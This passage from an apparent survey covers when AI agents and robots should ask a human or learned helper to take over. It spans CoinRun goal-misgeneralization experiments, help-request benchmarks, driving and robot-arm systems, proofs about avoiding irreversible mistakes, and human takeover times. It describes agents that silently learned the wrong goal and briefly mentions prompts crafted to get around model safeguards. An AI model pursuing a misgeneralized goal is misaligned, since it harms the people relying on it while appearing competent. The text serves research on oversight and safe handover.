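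Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could benefit an agent whose developers had not realised it had learned the wrong goal. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action and then handed back control. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the rewards at equal rates of asking.

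They first tested five rules for when to ask for help, all based on the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. Under one rule, the agent asks when the highest probability falls below a threshold. All five did about equally well, and better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found nothing there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

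Next they tried Deep SVDD, a standard detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as novelty. It barely improved on the five rules when applied to the image on the screen, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal features. Asking for help at random, on a fixed share of steps, clearly beat the five rules and roughly tied with the better version of the detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert probably gets more chances to steer the agent before it has passed the coin.

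To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels themselves to train two more policies for deciding when to ask for help, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than any other method.

| What the asking policy receives | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

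The policy that received the screen had learned to ask about the coin. The other apparently asked near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. The agent had never needed to detect it, because running to the right was always enough. The coin was therefore a blind spot, like the ambulance in the earlier driving example.

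### Why a crude rule won

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut summarises, changed the handover rule so that once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control until the end of the level. Two simple methods then performed best. Under MaxProb, the agent asks when its highest action probability is low, and under Heuristic, it asks with a small fixed probability on every step. Ensembles and SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand the whole level to the expert.

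The heuristic of asking for help with a 1% chance on each step works because failed attempts last longer. An agent that picks up the coin after 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while an agent that misses the coin and is still at the wall after 300 steps has a 95% chance. The rule therefore directs most of the help to the levels where the agent is failing, without detecting anything unusual.

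The new handover rule probably also explains why MaxProb improved. Under this rule, an expert who takes over at the wall can walk back for the coin. In the earlier experiment, the agent would have regained control on the next step and turned towards the wall again.

Both explanations depend on the wrong goal being harmless. An agent that reaches the wall loses only time, and the coin stays where it is. A robot that has been searching the wrong cupboard can sensibly ask for help after a long unsuccessful attempt, but that would be too late if it had been throwing away the wrong papers. Plaut acknowledges this and proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. Heuristic would lose its main advantage in that game.

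The differences are also fairly small. Average rewards in the 2026 results range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even an agent that never asks usually runs into the coin on its way to the wall. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

### Learning when to yield before meeting the expert

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested whether these findings hold beyond one game. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), the agent can hand over control and take it back. They compared 23 methods on 19 tasks: three grid mazes, 11 video games including CoinRun, and five tasks for a simulated robot arm.

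The agent never interacts with the expert during training, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues solved this by simulating the situation on the familiar training tasks. The fully trained agent stood in for the expert, and a deliberately under-trained copy stood in for the agent that needs help. They tried many thresholds in this simulation and used the best one in the real test.

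Each step on which the expert acts has a price. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = R_t - \alpha \bar{R}$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price. The second term applies only when the expert is in control. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, handing over a whole level then costs 5 of the 10 points, and at $\alpha = 1$ it costs all of them. Danesh and colleagues averaged the results over a range of prices, since different users would set different ones.

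No method came first on more than three of the 19 tasks. Asking for help at random, with a frequency tuned in rehearsal, again performed strongly. Simple rules based on the agent's action probabilities or similar outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD on 10 tasks, with the clearest advantage in the video games and on the robot arm. That comparison is a little unfair to Deep SVDD, because the team ran it with default settings.

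The rehearsal worked well. Methods that used it came first on 14 of the 19 tasks, and replacing it with a test on the real conditions brought little improvement on most tasks. But Danesh and colleagues had left out tasks where they could not make the under-trained copy perform roughly as badly as the real agent would after the shift, and they had seen the rehearsal do poorly on many of those. The rehearsal also requires a developer to know beforehand how badly the agent will perform in the new conditions.

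The main weakness was the simplicity of the rules. A policy trained on the real test conditions, with the real expert, did substantially better on 10 of the 19 tasks. On 15 of the 19, such policies did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the CoinRun result. An agent trained only to do a task keeps the information it needs for that task, which may not include the signs that it should ask for help.

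### Predicted danger and surprise

Two systems from 2026 return to AdaRIP's idea of learning from each takeover. SAGE, short for self-aware guided exploration, is a driving system that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. An ensemble of networks predicts what will happen next if the car takes a given action. From these predictions SAGE computes a score that Hu and colleagues call fear:

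$$F_t = \beta\,\hat{c}_t + (1 - \beta)\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, such as a collision, $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. A second score, called curiosity, measures how far the last prediction was from what then happened. High curiosity lowers the threshold for handing over control:

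$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

where $\rho(C_t)$ is the curiosity score, rescaled using its recent values. Suppose that fear is 0.4 and the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6. On a familiar road, where $\rho$ is 0, the threshold is 0.6 and the car drives on. If the last few predictions were poor and $\rho$ is 0.75, the threshold falls to 0.3 and the expert takes over for a short period. The system then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that it estimates were much better than its own.

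Hu and colleagues trained several systems on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company, and on altered versions in which other cars drove dangerously, for instance by cutting in. They then tested the systems on 100 scenes that none had trained on.

| System | Success, normal scenes | Success, dangerous scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 71.0% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
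| Earlier method with a learned danger signal (FNI-RL) | 83.8% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

In another simulated test, SAGE switched to a new route after 1,000 practice drives. Fear and takeovers rose immediately, then fell as it learned, and its performance dropped less than that of the other systems. On a small wheeled robot, the method succeeded in all 80 trials across four obstacle courses. On one course, the robot improved on its expert. The expert stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in, but the robot eventually learned to steer behind that vehicle.

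These are strong results for learning with an expert's help, but weaker evidence that SAGE asks at the right moments, because neither of the other systems in the table had an expert to learn from. HG-DAgger, an older method that does learn from an expert's corrections, is a fairer comparison. It succeeded in 70 of 80 trials on the robot, so the gap between it and SAGE is much smaller.

Hu and colleagues describe the uncertainty term as epistemic uncertainty, but their formula averages the noise that each network predicts and leaves out the disagreement between networks. If the networks predicted different futures, each with little noise, this term could stay low. Curiosity may partly compensate, but only after a prediction has turned out wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be inaccurate when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, and that SAGE does not guarantee safety.

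### A language model takes over

The other system is a controller for robot arms that Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *EqC*, short for equilibrium energy control. It plans each short movement by starting from random numbers and improving them in steps. A learned function, called the energy, guides the steps, with better movements having higher values. The training also fixes how much of the climb should remain at each point along the way. In an unfamiliar situation the actual climb tends to depart from this pattern, and the average departure serves as an alarm:

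$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat{x}) - E(x_k)}{\lVert \hat{x} - x_0 \rVert^2} - C(\tau_k)\right|$$

Here $x_k$ is the movement after $k$ of the $K$ steps, $\hat{x}$ is the finished movement, $\tau_k$ is the fraction of the way covered, and $C(\tau_k)$ is the climb that should remain. If $U$ stays above a threshold for several plans in a row, the robot hands control to the helper, who finishes the task. The recording is then added to the training data.

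In simulation, the alarm caught 77.9% of failures and went off in 8.5% of successful attempts. An earlier method, Diff-DAgger, caught 61.3% of failures and gave false alarms in 10.2% of successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of the attempts to set the alarm and the rest to test it. All the attempts came from the same eight sets of conditions, so the false alarm rate may not hold under kinds of change that the sample did not include.

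They then tested the full cycle on a real two-armed robot, giving each method the same amount of training data. The success rates are averages over three runs of 20 attempts each.

| Task | EqC before learning | EqC, alarm triggers takeover | EqC, person decides when to take over | Another controller with Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0% | 96.7% | 58.3% | 80.0% |
| Folding a garment | 30% | 98.3% | 55.0% | 81.7% |

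The comparison with a person's judgement is the most informative because only the timing of the takeover differed. The robot learned much less when a skilled operator watched it and stepped in as seemed necessary than when its own alarm triggered the interventions. This supports letting machines ask for help, at least for choosing what to learn, but it does not show that the alarm would prevent more accidents than an attentive person.

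In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human helper with a robot agent powered by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. To prepare, Astra analysed the 18 demonstrations from which the robot had learned to fold garments, wrote a control program, and improved it by practising on the physical robot. It then practised taking over with the garment already partly folded. After that, it took over whenever the alarm went off. Training the robot on six of Astra's recoveries, together with the original 18 demonstrations, raised the robot's success rate from 30% to 100%.

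That 100% success rate comes from 20 attempts and is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%. Still, the result is clear evidence that a machine can decide when it needs help, get that help from another machine and learn from it, with no person involved after the preparation.

### What a learned helper cannot supply

In these experiments the helper had usually already trained in the new conditions, which would be hard to arrange in practice. The CoinRun expert had trained with the coin in random places. When SAGE switched routes, its helper was a policy that had already trained on the new route. Such experiments test whether a machine can recognise when to call on a helper that knows the new conditions, which is an easier problem than dealing with a situation that is also new to the helper.

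A learned helper may also make the same mistakes as the system it helps. Suppose that a robot errs in 8% of cases and its helper in 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both fail in only 0.4% of cases, and the helper could correct 95% of the robot's mistakes. If they learned from the same recordings and tend to fail on the same cases, both might fail in 4% of cases, and the helper could correct only half of the robot's mistakes. The cost rule must therefore use the helper's error rate on the cases that the robot hands over, which may be far higher than its average.

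Astra, the helper in EqC, studied the same 18 demonstrations as the robot, so both could have picked up the same false assumption, for example if every garment in them had short sleeves. But Astra also had a language model's broad knowledge and its own practice on the robot. A human helper could share the robot's blind spots too, as the earlier experiment with a helper who drove badly near trucks showed. But people have usually learned from much more than the robot's training data.

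A robot can also learn its helper's bad habits, because AdaRIP and EqC store the helper's actions as examples to imitate. As the robot learns a bad habit, its uncertainty falls, so it may not ask for help the next time. SAGE gives less weight to helper actions that seem no better than the robot's own, but it compares the actions using a learned estimate that could be wrong in the same unfamiliar situation.

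Astra could practise folding a garment until it succeeded, because anyone can see whether a garment is properly folded. But some questions depend on a person's wishes rather than on skill. A learned helper would also have to ask the coffee robot's owner whether they want to keep the vase.

A program, however, is cheap, doesn't tire and can answer at once. The simulated experts in CoinRun, YRC-Bench and CARNOVEL responded within one simulation step. A robot folding laundry can pause until a human helper is ready, but a car approaching a roundabout needs an answer within a few seconds.

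## Can safe behaviour in new situations be proved?

Experiments with machines that ask for help show how often particular systems succeeded in particular tests. A proof can also cover untested situations, if they satisfy its assumptions. A small example shows why every such proof needs at least one assumption.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two actions it has never tried. One leads to "Heaven", where the agent earns 1 point on every later step. The other leads to "Hell", where it earns nothing. It can't leave either one. The agent has no information about which action is which, so it can only guess. If it guesses wrong on the first of 1,000 steps, it misses out on 999 points and can never use what it has learned.

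Most algorithms with proven guarantees learn by trying everything, and the proofs assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some proofs assume that the agent periodically returns to its starting point, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. By that standard, an agent that has made a disastrous mistake still performs perfectly if no available action would earn more reward. Neither approach suits a self-driving car, because a fatal crash cannot be undone.

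To do better than guess, the agent needs information that trial and error cannot safely provide. It might know in advance which actions are dangerous, have a fallback that is always safe, or be able to ask an operator.

### Answering only when certain

An agent that can ask for help must also recognise when to ask. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a strict standard for doing so. For every input, the learner must either give an answer within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth or say "I don't know" and then observe the outcome. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen level $\delta$. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed limit, whatever the inputs and their order.

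Their example is a bar with, say, ten regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there without another regular, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, and the learner keeps a list of those that fit every evening so far. If all the remaining pairs lead to the same prediction, that prediction must be right. If the predictions differ, the learner outputs "I don't know", and the evening's outcome eliminates at least one pair, so this can happen at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of guests could take 1,024 evenings.

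Never guessing can be expensive. Suppose that a light comes on only when certain switches, out of 50, are all in the right position. A learner that may guess "off" when unsure can find the rule with at most 51 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong could need on the order of $2^{25}$, or 33 million, "I don't know" answers. Randomness adds to the cost. By the formula that Li and colleagues use, estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes

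$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05} \approx 738$$

observations, and the learner must answer "I don't know" before each one.

The method also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list. If the bar has two instigators and only one has come so far, every remaining pair may have the first as its instigator. The learner will then confidently but wrongly predict a quiet evening when the second arrives alone.

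Li and colleagues designed the framework for agents that explore, so the agent in their main example deliberately tries the route whose cost it does not know. Where mistakes may be permanent, an agent that detects such a gap in its knowledge should ask for help instead.

### Asking for help when a mistake is final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that risks catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, on every step. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$. The chance of avoiding it on all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps, so a low average risk per step does not ensure safety over a long run.

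Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the operator, whose action in situation $x$ is $\pi(x)$:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the operator would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03. The goal is for regret to approach zero as $T$ grows while the number of questions stays sublinear in $T$, which means that the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. An agent that asks $\sqrt{T}$ times asks on 1% of steps when $T$ is 10,000 and on 0.1% when $T$ is a million.

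To ask less over time, the agent has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation. If the operator chose an action in situation $x'$, taking the same action in a similar situation $x$ is almost as safe as taking the operator's choice for $x$:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $L = 0.2$ and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the answer from one in the other adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

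Even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any agent that asks sublinearly many questions approaches 1, the highest possible value. The proof divides a line into short sections and picks the safe action in each at random, so an answer about one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing about at least 9,000 sections, and it is wrong about half the time in those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. The operator would certainly have avoided it.

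That operator's behaviour follows no pattern. The positive result assumes that the operator's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than $c$" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the longer of two gaps but not for the shorter. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, an agent can achieve both goals. The second condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

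The agent works as follows:

1. It proposes an action, using a weighted set of candidate policies.
2. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the operator chose that same action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks the operator, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. On a small random share of steps it asks anyway, and reduces the weight of the policies that were wrong.

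The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the added risk of each. Step 4 keeps mistakes rare, and step 3 limits the risk each one adds. If the agent acts without asking, the operator has chosen the same action in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, so by local generalisation the added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$.

A simplified version shows why the questions eventually stop. Suppose a situation is a single number between 0 and 1, and the agent asks whenever no answered situation lies within 0.05. Any two answered situations are then more than 0.05 apart, so at most 20 fit in the interval. The full algorithm may ask more questions, because it counts only answers that match the proposed action. If a situation consists of ten such numbers, the same spacing allows roughly $20^{10}$ questions, or about 10 trillion, which would take an operator more than 300,000 years to answer at one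 per second.

### When actions have lasting effects

An agent might avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the world, and the 2025 paper proved that it can.

Regret now means the operator's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same place and live with the consequences of their own actions. If the operator would be in Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the agent's regret grows on every step. Under local generalisation and the same limits on complexity, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

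$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions, that is, how many numbers describe a situation. Two earlier guarantees for such worlds, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, had assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

The proof splits the regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's situations are than those the operator would have reached, and how much worse the agent's actions are than the operator's would have been in the same situations. A borrowed action only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next, so if the agent makes few mistakes, its path stays statistically close to the operator's. The total loss is then at most about $T$ times the regret in the catastrophe problem.

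If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for one dimension and 100 million steps come to about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of one in 10,000, for a total of 1%. The agent asks a million questions, which is also 1% of the steps. The bounds are much weaker with more dimensions.

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps on which the agent asks | Steps needed before that share falls to 1% |
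|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The agent in this proof starts with no knowledge and learns only from the operator's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of training data could improve the bounds considerably, but they have not proved this, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The result also depends on how good the operator is, since an agent that closely imitates a reckless driver has low regret.

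### A safe fallback and nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the operator. On each step their agent either commits (follows a policy it learned earlier) or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and an agent that abstains never finds out what committing would have earned.

The agent can measure how far each situation is from one where its policy is known to work. The reward for committing can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so losses can be huge far away but cannot appear suddenly next to a safe situation. This rules out Heaven or Hell, where nothing about the situation limits how bad an untried action can be.

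Even here, an algorithm cannot always avoid both the risk of a large loss and the risk of missing a large gain. Suppose that a run has 1,000 steps, $L$ is 1, and every situation is 1,000 units away. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 999. Committing once could therefore lose 999, while never committing could forgo a total of 1,000.

If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the agent can do better. It always abstains outside a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar situation, and it divides that region into small boxes. It commits in each box until it can conclude from the average result, after allowing for noise and for variation within the box, that committing does harm. From then on it abstains there. For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so with $L = 1$ no trial has an expected loss of more than about 14.

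Liaw and Plaut proved that this agent's regret, now measured against the best possible choices, is sublinear. In one dimension, the part of the bound that comes from trials in the trusted region grows as $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$. Ignoring constants, this part is 1.9 million after a million steps, while an agent that never acts has a regret of at most one million. The bound becomes smaller than the inactive agent's maximum regret only after tens of millions of steps.

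The agent also learns by causing harm. This harm is limited, but the limit rises with the length of the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any loss stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, so the model describes fatal accidents poorly. The agent must also know $L$ and the amount of noise beforehand, and abstaining must always be safe, which it is not for a car in traffic.

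### Refusing to classify some inputs

A program that sorts batches of files or scans can look at all the new inputs before it answers, which gives it an advantage over an agent that acts step by step. Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proof, described earlier, applies to learners that must classify every input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allowed the learner to refuse to classify some inputs.

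Their learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. It outputs a classifier $h$ and the set of inputs it will classify. With high probability, it misclassifies at most a small share of the new inputs and refuses at most a small share of inputs like those in training. There is no fixed limit on how many new inputs it refuses, because sometimes it should refuse nearly all of them.

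The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ in the ordinary way. It then searches the same class of rules for one that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and refuses to answer wherever the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no more such rules. The true rule also fits the training data, so if it disagreed with $h$ on many of the inputs Rejectron still answers, the search would have found it, and $h$ must therefore be right about most of them. The coffee robot's rules about vases would also trigger a refusal, since they agree on every training scene but disagree once enough vases appear.

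The batch matters because some problems are visible only in a group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from before 2019, which contain no cases of COVID-19. A single new scan might look normal, but a dense cluster of nearly identical ones is suspicious. An adversary who finds one picture that the classifier gets wrong can also send it thousands of times, and a method that judges each picture separately could accept every copy.

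In an experiment with handwritten letters, the training data contained only lower-case letters and the new inputs mixed lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm classified accurately, and most of the inputs it refused to classify were capitals.

This protection requires more data. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, reaching a 1% error rate takes on the order of 1,000 examples in ordinary learning and 100,000 with this protection, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such an increase. If even the best rule in the class is wrong about 1% of inputs, an algorithm can guarantee only a combined rate of errors and refusals closer to 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the right answer for each input does not change after training, and that the program can efficiently find the rule with the fewest errors, which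 is very hard for many classes.

### Certifying or refusing a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by having the learner accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs rather than individual ones. If it accepts the batch, it outputs a classifier whose error on those inputs is, with high probability, below a chosen level. It must usually accept if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, because otherwise it could avoid errors by rejecting every batch.

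One method rejects a batch of new inputs if the learned rule could be wrong on too many of them. Suppose a car should brake whenever the gap ahead is shorter than some unknown distance, and the training data show that this distance is between 19.9 and 20.1 metres. If only 0.5% of the new gaps fall within that range, the error rate cannot exceed 0.5%, however different the other gaps are from those in training. If 30% fall within it, the learner rejects the batch. For more complicated rules, the learner also compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the old and new inputs.

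The certificate requires no assumption about the new inputs, but these fast algorithms require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast learning probably needs some such assumption, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. It proves that without one, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. A learner that rejects a batch has found some difference between old and new inputs, and a program can work out which inputs to refuse by repeating this in smaller and smaller regions.

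The same paper avoids this difficulty for flat boundaries. If the learner can choose points and request their labels before it sees the new inputs, it can learn quickly without any assumption about the training distribution. Asking a knowledgeable person can therefore replace an assumption about the data as well as supply missing information.

Other work has extended the certificates to more kinds of models. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this type for broad classes of regression, where the answer is a number instead of a category.

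No certificate can rule out a change in which answers are correct. The guarantees include a term $\lambda$, the lowest total of old and new error that any single rule in the class can achieve. In the textbook case where cats and dogs swap names, every answer that was right before the change is wrong afterwards, and vice versa, so $\lambda$ is 100%. The learner must still accept the photographs because they haven't changed, and its certificate holds even if it is wrong about every one.

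Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that $\lambda$ generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new conditions. A standard version of the guarantee allowed an error of $\lambda$ plus the best achievable error on the old data, and Stavropoulos removed the second term by training the classifier differently. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time both before and after the shift, $\lambda$ is 10%, and the guaranteed limit on the error falls from 15% to 10%, plus a small margin in both cases.

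### Cameras and language models

The pixel difference between two camera images is a poor measure of distance. A cloud over the road changes nearly every pixel but requires no change in driving, while a child in the distance changes only a few and may require braking. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable encoding of situations only has to exist. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest answered situation, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs could estimate, but the detector would have to be perfect. In the earlier ambulance example, two situations that require different actions are zero distance apart, so local generalisation fails however large $L$ is.

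The number of dimensions is another obstacle. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 dimensions. Networks compress images into far fewer features, but the table above shows that even ten dimensions are too many for the bound to be useful. The bounds describe the worst case. Real traffic probably has enough structure for an agent to need far fewer questions, but these theorems do not show how many it would need.

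The batch methods are closer to practical use for some cameras than for others. A hospital that reads a day's scans overnight has all its new inputs at once, and what counts as a tumour rarely changes. It could refuse suspicious groups of scans, although the efficient certificates would not apply because scans do not follow a bell curve. A car cannot wait for a batch before it brakes, though its developers could examine the day's pictures afterwards.

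Language models fit these assumptions less well. Plaut points out that most of their training data is not public, so outsiders cannot directly measure how far a new request is from that data. Similar wording is also a weak guide to whether a request is safe. "Delete the backup after copying the files" and "delete the backup before copying the files" differ by one word, but only the second risks losing everything. Liaw and Plaut's proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but in a long task each input depends on what the model did before.

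Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee covers inputs chosen by an adversary, which would help against people who write prompts to get around a model's safeguards. But it applies only when the input alone determines the right answer. Whether a model should delete a file may depend on whether another copy exists, and the request may not include that information.

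## Can people take over in time, and what if nobody can?

Most of the experiments and proofs so far assume an operator who answers immediately and well. A real operator has to notice the request, work out what is happening, recall a skill they may not have used for months, and act before time runs out.

How much a car relies on a person to take over depends on its level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3 the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. The car must handle its own failures within the area and conditions it was designed for, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

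### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem, mainly in industrial plants where computers ran the process and people watched. Designers automate what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the cases they could not automate. Automation also removes the routine work that used to keep operators in practice.

Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a computer may handle the controls like a novice. A novice overshoots and has to correct, while an experienced operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth actions. People also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

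Understanding also takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information.

Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

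Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or else practice in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so simulator training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from scattered studies and doesn't test its claims. A small experiment suggests how much practice such skills need. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), 20 people guided a simulated rescue robot that could navigate by itself or follow a joystick. They first trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could pass a test course. They were still improving after five more runs, about an hour and a quarter into the experiment. The study didn't measure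 how fast the skill fades.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have often measured how long drivers take to take over from automated cars, mostly in driving simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured the time from when the car requested a takeover, or the hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds.

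| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |

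The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Takeover time measures drivers' willingness as well as their ability, and drivers take longer when they are given more time. The 19.79 seconds in the last row came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

These averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of people who need much more time than average. In one experiment it cites, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, about one driver in 12 would need more than seven seconds and one in 80 more than ten. Those drivers were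 not in a hurry, so fewer might be that slow in an emergency.

Experiments most often give drivers seven seconds of warning. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and regulators have set legal minimums for some cars. But at 120 km/h, a 15-second warning requires the car to detect the problem from 500 metres away. It can do that for the end of a mapped motorway, but hardly for a mattress in the road. Drivers may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues prefer a warning time that adapts to the driver and the situation, but the relationship they propose for calculating it has not been tested.

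Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and that its averages don't show collisions, which are outliers. Drivers with little time tend to respond fast and overreact. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants in a simulator usually expect something to happen. The evidence supports level 3 automation for problems the car can predict well in advance, but gives much less support to handing a driver a sudden emergency.

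### Air France 447

Minutes may not be enough for someone who misunderstands the situation. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot was conventional software rather than a learned system, but it handed over control because its inputs had become unreliable, a reason that applies to learned systems too.

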